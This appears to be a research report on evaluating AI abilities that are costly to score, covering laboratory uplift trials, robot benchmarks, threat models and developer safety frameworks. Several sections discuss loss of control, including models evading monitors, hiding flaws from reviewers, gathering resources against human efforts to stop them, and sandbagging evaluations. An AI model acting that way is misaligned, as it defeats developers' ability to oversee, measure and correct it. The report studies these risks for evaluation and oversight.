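Monitors often treat the ability to work on long tasks and the judgment to choose what to pursue as one skill, partly because the best-known measure of long tasks, METR's time horizon, is based mostly on software tasks. A longer horizon shows that agents can keep working toward a goal that a program can check. The agents in the shadow evaluations could also keep working for days, but they failed because they could not tell which results were worth pursuing. Longer coding tasks would not have revealed this weakness.

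Evaluators can sometimes turn a hard-to-score situation into a test that a program can mark. In *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) explains how Andon Labs, which he co-founded, builds repeatable evaluations from the histories of its real cafes, shops and radio stations. A new model can then face the same awkward supplier or unexpected request as an earlier agent. But the history only records how people responded to the earlier agent's decision, so if the new model decides differently, the evaluator has to guess how they would have responded.

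## What is known about physical and laboratory skill?

AI models answer written questions about laboratory problems better than most expert virologists, but in the largest hands-on trial so far they did not clearly help beginners do the work. AI systems that control robots still can't complete everyday tasks reliably.

Guiding a person through a physical task and controlling a robot are separate abilities. When a model guides someone, it gives instructions and the person does the looking and handling. A model that controls a robot has to turn camera images into movements and correct its own mistakes. A chatbot that can't move a robot arm might still teach someone to grow cells, so slow progress in robotics doesn't show that models can't help with laboratory work.

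### Written tests of laboratory knowledge

The best-known written test of laboratory guidance is the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), which asks how to carry out experiments and fix ones that have gone wrong. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). The test leaves out openly hazardous material, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats it as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a biological attack. The report's score covers only 107 of the 279 questions in the version it used and excludes the 172 that require images, so it doesn't measure whether the model can recognize a problem by sight.

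Other written tests come closer to daily laboratory work. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts at writing protocols, the step-by-step instructions for experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, because the images in published papers are tidier than what researchers see at the bench. (A wet lab is one where people handle liquids, cells and other samples.)

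*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real projects up to a decision and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. Agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed they had the necessary knowledge. The criteria reward agreement with the laboratory's actual decision, which may not always have been the best choice.

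Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with and without AI help. Most of the early ones tested only planning on paper. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage over internet access. Newer models helped much more with work at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI beat beginners without it on seven of eight benchmarks, and beat experts on three of the four that had expert scores. According to the review, the AI group was 4.16 times as accurate as the group with only the internet.

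### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at the research organization Active Site that tested whether such help carries over to laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 beginners had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

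An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before they were assigned to a group.

The five tasks imitated steps in building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants measured tiny volumes of liquid, kept human cells alive, assembled pieces of DNA into rings called plasmids, produced a virus not known to cause disease, and measured RNA. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could repeat each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

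The main outcome was success at all three middle tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. The intervals in the table are approximate and calculated from the counts.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | −1.4 (−9 to 6) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.5 (−2 to 29) |
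| Cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 17.2 (2 to 33) |

The AI group's success rate on the core tasks was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore can't rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of success, or that it cut the chance by three-quarters.

The AI group's advantage was clearer in partial progress. The group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more of its members completed the step. The steps are not independent, because someone who stops early misses every later step in the task. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries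 less weight than the outcome they had chosen in advance.

Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of about 22,600 hours in the laboratory. The persuasion trial described earlier would take its 4,900 participants about 2,350 hours in total. Laboratory trials also need equipment, supplies and safety supervision, and one trial of this size could not settle the main question.

### What could explain the gap?

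The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at the success rates it observed. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a companion study in which experts and skilled forecasters expected 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Raising that chance to 80% with the trial's one-sided test would take roughly 315 people per group, four times as many as took part.

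Small numbers probably don't explain the whole gap. The upper end of the pooled estimate, 2.62, is well below the 4.16-fold gain in the computer study. The comparison is loose, since the first figure is for completed laboratory tasks and the second is for correct answers, but it suggests that AI helped less with laboratory work.

A common explanation is tacit knowledge, which Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* describes as the important, unwritten details that people learn by watching someone else, even in work as basic as moving liquid between containers. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. The cell culture results fit it less well. Hong and colleagues had expected sterile technique and judging cells by eye to be hard without a teacher, but more than half of the internet group succeeded.

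Beginners may also have used the models badly. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Heavier use did not predict success at cell culture, but this is weak evidence against the explanation, because people who are struggling may ask more questions and the amount of use is a poor measure of its quality. The computer study is better evidence that beginners did not get the most out of the models, because those with AI often did worse than the models alone on tasks that required no manual skill.

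The models also gave bad advice. In the DNA assembly task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set before starting laboratory work. In the original data, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials appeared to have chosen correctly, but only 12 made the right plasmids, which suggested that most had failed in the laboratory.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organization RAND, changed the interpretation of these results by checking the participants' notebooks and conversations. Many people had ordered the right pieces along with others, then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could work, and 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 41% instead of 21%.

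More than half of the 60 therefore failed at a step that can be done entirely on a computer. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have made the plasmids. That estimate is probably too high, because people who planned correctly may also have been more careful at the bench.

The notebooks can separate bad plans from later failures for this one task. They can't fully separate weak models from poor use, because the models gave less reliable advice when people wrote poor prompts. They also can't show how many of the later failures came from a lack of tacit skill, since a workable plan can still contain bad instructions for a later step. A trial could separate these causes by giving one group of beginners a correct written plan, a second group a model, and a third group a model operated by an expert.

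### Trials with newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. Their finding is about the models' advice, not what beginners do with it. There appears to be no published trial in which beginners did laboratory work with help from 2026 models.

OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a DNA assembly protocol over several rounds of real experiments, and the model introduced a new mechanism. This is evidence that a model can learn from laboratory results, but the project did not test whether the model could teach a beginner.

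AI also seems to help working scientists less in the laboratory than at their desks. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found this difference even though researchers use AI a great deal. Lack of training is therefore unlikely to be the only obstacle.

### What it takes to score a robot

Evaluators score a robot's control software, called a policy, by running it many times on a robot and judging each attempt. Someone has to set up the objects before the first attempt and reset them after each one. Telling a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time takes about 385 attempts per policy for 80% statistical power. If an attempt and its reset take five minutes, testing one policy on a single task takes about 32 hours of robot and staff time.

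*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest evaluations of this kind, held in September and October 2026. It compared five policies built for robots and three general AI agents, using robots that ranged from a cheap single arm to a walking humanoid, at sites that included homes, food courts and factories. The project employs up to 30 full-time operators.

In the main test, two systems attempt the same task on the same robot, with the same objects, starting positions and time limit. The comparison is blinded so a system's name can't influence the verdict. The team made 5,699 such comparisons at 124 sites, or about 11,400 attempts. *RoboArena* (2025), a similar earlier project, made just over 600 comparisons of seven systems.

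The general agents performed about as well as the specialized policies, although none of the systems completed tasks reliably. This is some evidence that general ability carries over to physical work, at least when someone connects the model to a robot's controls.

A second test measured how well the specialized policies learn. Before scoring began, people guided the robots through 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, 2,000 in all, and each policy was trained on them. No policy then completed any of the five humanoid tasks, but average progress through those tasks ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%. A pass-or-fail score would have been zero for every policy and hidden these differences, just as it would have hidden the partial progress in Active Site's trial.

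Rankings also depended heavily on the robot. Agreement across the different robots and their tasks was only 0.24, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. A monitor that tests policies on one type of arm therefore learns little about which would do best on another. Rankings before the extra training also poorly predicted rankings after it.

Choosing comparisons carefully can reduce the number of evaluations needed to rank systems. Nguyen and colleagues needed 400 to 500 evaluations to reach about 90% agreement with the full ranking when they concentrated on the most informative pairs of systems, and roughly 1,000 when they sampled pairs evenly. But a ranking doesn't show how often any of the systems succeeds.

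### How far does simulation predict physical results?

Simulation removes most of this labor. It helps find obvious failures and lets researchers vary one condition at a time, such as the position of an object. *X2Real* (2026), which introduces a simulated robot benchmark, describes simulation as a complement to physical tests that overcomes only some of their limitations. A simulator has to approximate the sensor noise, delays and contact behavior of objects that are present in physical tests.

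How well simulated scores predict physical ones depends on the task and on how closely the simulator reproduces the robot's cameras, movements and surroundings. Policy rankings differ so much between real robots that even a perfect simulation of one would be a weak guide to the others. A monitor can check a simulator by running the same policies on the physical robot and comparing both the rankings and the success rates, but it must first pay for those physical trials.

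Laboratory automation combines planning an experiment with controlling the equipment, and a model that could do both would not need a beginner to do the physical work. Tests of it still rely on simulation. The GPT-6.2 safety report, as described in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), includes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone, using harmless organisms. *LabVLA* (2026) trained a robot policy to follow fixed laboratory procedures, also in simulation. It describes the gap between its scores and a system that people could trust in a real laboratory as "substantial," because equipment drifts, chemicals vary and samples become contaminated. The policy also can't choose or revise a procedure, the skill agents lacked in *LabBench*.

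## Are the costly domains the ones that matter most for risk?

Three of the five threats that developers and regulators watch depend heavily on skills that are costly to score: large-scale manipulation on persuasion, loss of human control on long-term strategy, and biological weapons on laboratory skill. The fourth threat, cyberattacks, depends mostly on skills that a program can check, and AI-assisted attacks rose sharply in 2026. The fifth, automated AI research, falls in between, because AI can speed up the work before it can reliably choose what to work on.

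### Five threats and the abilities they require

AI companies' safety policies focus on severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It describes loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

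The table divides each threat into abilities, based mainly on how OpenAI's and Google's policies describe dangerous levels of capability. The division is a judgment, because the policies only outline how each harm would happen.

| Threat | Abilities required | What a program can score | Best current evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Finding software flaws, exploiting them, carrying out many steps undetected | Exploits and simulated attacks; flaw-finding only in part | About fifteen benchmarks, expert tests and reports of real attacks |
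| Automated AI research | Coding, running experiments, choosing questions, interpreting unclear results | Coding, and experiments with a numerical goal | Developers' records of their own work; a few shadow evaluations |
| Biological weapons | Knowledge, planning, hands-on laboratory work | Written questions and some planning | Strong scores on written tests; one large laboratory trial with no clear benefit to beginners |
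| Large-scale manipulation | Persuasion, choosing targets, sustaining a campaign | The number of messages, but not their effect | Randomized trials of short conversations |
| Loss of human control | Strategy, deception, evading monitors, gaining access and resources | Whether a model gets past a particular monitor or barrier in a test | Controlled tests and reviews of how developers use agents |

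### The threats that depend on costly abilities

Large-scale manipulation depends on persuasion, which evaluators can measure well only with human participants. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its manipulation threshold at the ability to change beliefs and behavior systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. Models have beaten human experts at persuasion in trials, but those trials were short and used paid participants, so they can't show whether a model has reached that threshold.

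Loss of control involves abilities that are hard to score. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for this threat. In the middle tier, a model can hide flaws in software well enough that expert reviewers miss them, and can reliably evade many methods of detection. In the top tier, it outperforms leading experts on open-ended projects and can gather resources while people try to stop it. Testing these abilities properly takes expert reviewers, long projects and opponents who respond to what the model does.

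Evaluators can automate parts of such a test. For example, they can give a model a secret side task and have a program record whether a monitor raises an alarm. The result applies only to that monitor in that setting, and it shows only what the model can do when told to. A model that can escape control may have no tendency to try. Measuring that tendency takes different tests, preferably in situations that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use.

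Persuasion also contributes to loss of control. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a harmful plan without human direction, includes social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access).

For biological weapons, laboratory work is the ability that is expensive to test. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold if it could give people with only basic training enough help to create known biological or chemical threats. Written tests alone can't establish whether a model meets it, since beginners in the Active Site trial gained much less from AI than expected from test scores. OpenAI's policy lists laboratory studies among the in-depth tests that the company can add to its automated tests.

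### How the EU's risk categories compare with benchmark questions

The Code of Practice for the European Union's AI Act names four main risks from the most powerful general-purpose models: harmful manipulation, cyber offense, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It also lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities, or behavioral tendencies, that developers should consider when assessing these risks.

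*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) matched 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to those lists. No question tested a model's ability to evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research autonomously. None tested whether models would collude or come into conflict with other AI systems.

| Risk in the EU Code | Questions counted toward it | Share of all questions | Questions on the most closely related ability |
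|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN threats | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offense | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 5 on autonomy, none on evading oversight |

The 88.2% for manipulation is misleading because only about 0.3% of the questions concern manipulation itself. About 94% of the count behind the 88.2% consists of questions on discriminatory bias and on hallucination, the tendency to state false information as fact. Most of the hallucination questions are ordinary exam questions, labeled this way because a wrong answer would be a false statement. Prandi and colleagues also added up the categories, so a question with two labels could count twice.

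The loss-of-control count also overstates how much that risk is tested. Of its 844 questions, 813 are labeled "misalignment," and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model could answer them all correctly and still resist being shut down.

Despite the zeros, these abilities may be tested elsewhere. Prandi and colleagues deliberately left out coding and mathematics benchmarks, and their six benchmarks include no specialist tests of biology or hacking. Coding benchmarks are relevant to both cyberattacks and AI research, and RE-Bench and PaperBench test AI research directly. Prandi and colleagues also acknowledge that developers commission confidential evaluations. They conclude only that widely used public benchmarks can't by themselves show that a model meets the Code's requirements.

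The counts for rare abilities are also uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned the labels and agreed well with human experts on 597 questions, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. But a sample of that size would probably contain no cyber questions if only 31 exist among 194,955. Some totals also differ slightly between the paper's tables, such as 104,640 and 106,680 for hallucination, but the differences are too small to affect the argument.

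Nobody appears to have repeated the count with 2026 benchmarks. A new count that included specialist tests would find far more on cyberattacks and probably more on AI research, but would be less likely to fill the gap in manipulation.

### Cyberattacks are urgent and comparatively easy to measure

The best argument against worrying about costly domains comes from computer security. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and a program can check whether the exploit works. Developers can therefore train and test models on exploits much as they do on other code.

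Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organizations in April because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. So monitors relying on automatic scores could detect a dangerous jump in ability within about two months of the model's announcement.

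Other tests had similar results. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But the journalist Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

Measurement was weaker for the other half of the skill, finding flaws. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that still had room for models to improve, so it looked at real software instead. Across 21 major organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. This could mean that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws, but organizations were also spending far more on looking for them, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic.

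A harder test, on the widely used and heavily checked code library curl, suggested a smaller gain. The library's maintainers had already run several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that the new model's advantage was more in judging which flaws were real and serious.

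Streetlight bias can occur within a field that is mostly checkable. A working exploit proves that a flaw exists, but nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real program, so evaluators can't tell how many a model missed.

Even so, tests of hacking ability have changed what developers do. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and had put its largest planned training run on hold. The two main reasons it gave were an incident involving Hugging Face and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might have reached the highest cyber threshold.

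OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI had given any model. The rating means the model, given suitable tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system during expert-led tests, and built working exploits. Automatic tests gave useful warnings about hacking, but the evidence for the rating also included work by human experts.

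Real attacks have increased too. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in November of "a marked rise" since September. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI.

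The British agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not of a new kind. Attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. The increase may therefore reflect wider access to abilities that models already had, which is a reason to monitor prices and availability as well as the strongest models.

These reports support the view that some of the most urgent dangers lie in the measured domains. They don't show that cyberattacks are the most severe threat, because none of the harm they describe comes close to OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. The comparison is also biased toward cyberattacks, because companies often detect and report breaches, while people manipulated by an AI may never realize it.

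### Can one missing ability hold back a threat?

Google defines its critical capability levels as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm in a given way. Because the model needs all of them, the one it acquires last can determine when the threat becomes real, even if a program can test most of the others.

Suppose an attack has ten independent steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model succeeds at nine of the steps 99% of the time and at the last one 10% of the time. Its average success rate per step is 90%, but it completes the whole attack only about 9% of the time. Perfecting the nine easy steps would raise this to 10%, while improving the hard step to 50% would raise it to 46%. If the hard step is the costly one to score, a monitor who tests only the other nine will overestimate the present danger and then miss any improvement on the hard step.

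There is usually more than one way to cause a harm, however. Each route becomes possible when the last ability it needs arrives, and the threat becomes real when the first route is complete. If t is the date on which an ability arrives, the date of the threat is

T = min over routes (max of t over the abilities on that route).

A model trying to get into a protected system might exploit a flaw in the software or persuade an employee to reveal a password. If models became good enough at hacking in 2026 and at persuasion in 2029, the system would be at risk from 2026. OpenAI's policy similarly warns that a model combining strong hacking with long-range autonomy could get around the barriers and monitoring that restrict it, which could undermine the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk.

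Repeated attempts can also make up for weak ability. With a 9% chance of success each time, 25 independent attempts give about a 91% chance of at least one success. This suits an attacker who can try thousands of computers, because little is lost when an attempt fails and success is obvious. It suits laboratory work much less, because each attempt takes weeks and uses up materials. Persuading one official is harder still to repeat, since a clumsy first attempt may make the official suspicious.

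People can also supply a missing ability, so the scarcest ability depends on who is using the model. A beginner may lack laboratory skill that a trained biologist already has. OpenAI sets separate thresholds partly for this reason. "High" covers helping beginners create known threats, while "Critical" covers helping experts create highly dangerous new ones, or a model that could complete the process through connected equipment without people. Trials with beginners can't show how much a model would add to an expert's abilities.

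### Testing the argument on AI research

Automated AI research is a good test of the scarcest-ability argument because agents are uneven at it. They do much of the engineering well, but in shadow evaluations they made poor decisions about which ideas to pursue.

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement gives the argument a number to work with. One sign that a model has reached it is that the company can make a full generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and can keep that up for several months. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

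1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Suppose coding and running experiments take 70% of a project's time, and choosing questions and interpreting results take the other 30%. Making the first part ten times faster makes the project 2.7 times faster. Even if that part took no time at all, the project would be only 3.3 times faster. To make the project five times faster, AI has to speed up at least 80% of the work, however good it is at coding.

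Poor judgment would therefore delay the highest threshold in this example, but the project would still go almost three times as fast. Google's policy has a separate level for each of these outcomes. A model reaches the "acceleration" level when its use makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past, which could happen while people still choose every research direction. It reaches the "automation" level when it can fully replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at about the same cost. That would require research judgment as well as coding.

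OpenAI's reports of its own work fit this distinction. By October 2026, its agents completed nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help, while its researchers still criticized the agents' judgment. So agents can automate a lot of work without good judgment, but the reports don't show how much this speeds up AI progress as a whole.

An agent may also be able to make up for some lack of judgment by trying more ideas. If 30% of a good researcher's ideas work and only 15% of an agent's do, the agent can match the researcher by testing twice as many. This works when tests need little computing power and give clear results, as in a search for faster code. It works less well when an idea helps only very large models, because each proper test needs a lot of computing power and small tests can mislead, as they did for the agents in the shadow evaluations.

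The scarcest-ability argument is therefore stronger for full automation than for acceleration. A monitor who tracks only coding may expect full automation too early, while one who waits for agents to show good judgment may miss a dangerous acceleration. Google plans to reduce the risk of both errors by considering its own research progress alongside capability tests. This measures the outcome of interest more directly, but only Google has the data.

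### What developers and the EU chose to track

Institutions have made different choices about the threats that are expensive to evaluate, especially manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework covers. The framework now tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm that was not possible with the tools of 2021, and if that harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI must also be able to build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm. The testing requirement is practical, but it also builds a form of streetlight bias into the policy, since a dangerous ability can go untracked because it is hard to measure.

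OpenAI gave two reasons for removing persuasion: persuasion risks do not fit the framework's criteria, which apply to its definition of severe harm, and many of these risks need societal solutions. It did not cite difficulty of measurement. The company says it also forbids using its products to manipulate political views and investigates influence operations.

Difficulty of measurement probably mattered more for loss of control. OpenAI placed long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards and several related abilities in its Research Categories. Capabilities in this group need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, or could weaken safeguards without directly causing harm. OpenAI promises to develop better tests for them, which partly offsets the bias.

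The order of testing can introduce the same bias. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers before release. If the results stay below preset levels, OpenAI's safety advisers may decide that no further action is needed. An automated test that misses an ability could therefore prevent the more expensive test that would have found it. OpenAI plans occasional in-depth studies to check its automated tests, and these studies would reduce the risk if they happen often enough.

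Legal requirements have since brought manipulation back into one of OpenAI's policies. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets the EU Code and a Californian law on advanced AI. The framework covers all four of the EU's risks, but it has no capability tiers for manipulation and describes OpenAI's method for assessing that risk as early-stage. OpenAI expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before release. Monitoring may reveal a coordinated campaign that no test of a single conversation could, but it starts only once people can use the model, and OpenAI can't monitor campaigns that run on other companies' models.

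By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and the April 2026 version keeps it, labeled "exploratory." Google DeepMind (2026) also described its randomized trials of manipulation with human participants.

The threshold does not specify how large a change in belief counts as substantial, or how many people it must affect. Google can therefore measure manipulation without having defined what result would mean a model had crossed the threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticizes the whole policy for relying on the company's own judgment with limited external accountability. That is a bigger problem when a threshold is vague.

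| Threat | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Google's framework (April 2026) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Three tiers | Critical level | Named risk |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Part of loss of control | Two critical levels | Listed capability |
| Biological weapons | Tracked | Three tiers | Critical level and a lower warning level | Named risk |
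| Manipulation | Not covered | Covered, without tiers | Exploratory critical level | Named risk |
| Loss of control | Mostly in Research Categories | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Warning level for stealth and awareness of its situation | Named risk |

Both companies set their firmest thresholds for threats with many automatic tests, such as cyberattacks, and for biological weapons, where tests are costly but the possible harm is enormous. Ease of measurement therefore explains only part of what they track. It may better explain their tentative wording on manipulation and loss of control.

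The policies are still changing. When OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026, it said it needed a broader approach than its current Preparedness Framework and would revise the framework. Two weeks later, it still used the framework's thresholds to rate Astra.

### When limited capability is the main protection

Measuring abilities that are costly to test matters most when a developer's other protections are uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training.

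METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR had made similar assessments for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

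If a model is safe because it can't do something, evaluators need an upper limit on what the model can do. Tests normally provide a lower limit, because someone may later get more out of the same model with better tools or instructions. OpenAI's policies explicitly treat a single round of testing as a lower limit.

Costly tests make it especially hard to establish an upper limit. If a model fails all of n independent attempts, the highest success rate still consistent with those failures at 95% confidence is

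1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an agent fails all 20 attempts at a task, its true success rate could plausibly still be as high as 14%. After 300 failures in 300 attempts, that upper limit falls to about 1%. An evaluator can run 300 short coding attempts quite cheaply, but 300 shadow evaluations at the budget Kirgis and colleagues allowed would cost up to $900,000 for the agents' model use alone, not including the work of reading the papers.

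These figures assume that the model is trying to succeed, but it might perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's policy suggests either finding ways to draw out the model's full ability or assuming a cautious upper limit on it. Reading the model's written reasoning can help reveal sandbagging, but according to InfoQ, OpenAI's safety report on Astra described a substantial decline in how well such reasoning can be monitored.

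A finding of limited capability also goes out of date quickly. Software time horizons doubled about every 110 days in late 2026. If the ability that limits a threat improved at that rate, a model family that needed to become three times as capable to be dangerous would get there in less than six months.

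## How can abilities without an automatic score be monitored?

AI models can grade much of the work that a simple program can't, but evaluators have to keep checking those grades against the grades of human experts. Evaluators can also score some judgments once the outcome is known. For other abilities, they can study a few real projects closely, use the judges of existing contests, or pay for a trial with human participants. One such trial can be worth more than a hundred cheap tests, depending mostly on how long the ability has gone unmeasured and whether anyone would act on the result.

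### Grading with a model

A model grader is an AI model that marks another model's output. The evaluator gives it the task, the output and usually a rubric, a written list of criteria such as "names the filing deadline." The grader checks whether the output meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points. Some graders instead compare two outputs and pick the better one. Experts then mark a sample of the same outputs to test how reliable the grader is.

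*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of grading on professional work. Its tasks were written by people with an average of 14 years' experience, and each takes an expert about seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation scored each model by comparing its work with a professional's, without being told which was which, and choosing the better one. Each comparison took over an hour. Three experts judged each of three attempts at 220 tasks, so each model required 1,980 comparisons and about 2,000 hours of expert time.

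OpenAI also built a grader from GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. To measure agreement, the team gave each verdict a value of 1 if it favored the model, 0 if it favored the professional and ½ for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between their values. Average agreement was 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between the grader and the experts.

The gap of five percentage points looks small, but two people tossing coins to pick a winner would agree half the time. Measured from 50%, the experts' agreement was about 21 points above chance and the grader's about 16, or three-quarters as much. (The exact chance level depends on how often judges declare a tie.)

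Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's, so grading became less reliable as the models improved. The grader also did worse on work by OpenAI's more capable models, which fits other evidence that models favor their own writing. It could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access.

Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and do not consider the grader a full substitute. But Kapoor and colleagues note that people commonly report GDPval results from GDPval-AA, a version graded by a model. Readers of a GDPval score should therefore check whether human experts or a model graded the work.

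### When can a grader replace an expert?

A grader's choice between two answers can depend on which one it reads first. Marking each answer separately avoids this problem, but it doesn't remove a model's preference for its own writing. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites work linking this preference to how familiar the text is to the grader, so using another company's model as the grader may not remove it. The same review mentions two small graders whose marks were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel.

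Graders do best on narrow questions. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), three graders each checked one property of proposed laws. The validity grader's kappa with the experts' combined verdict was 0.82, close to the experts' average of 0.87 with one another. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) also reviews research in which graders' marks came close to human marks when tasks were structured and criteria were explicit.

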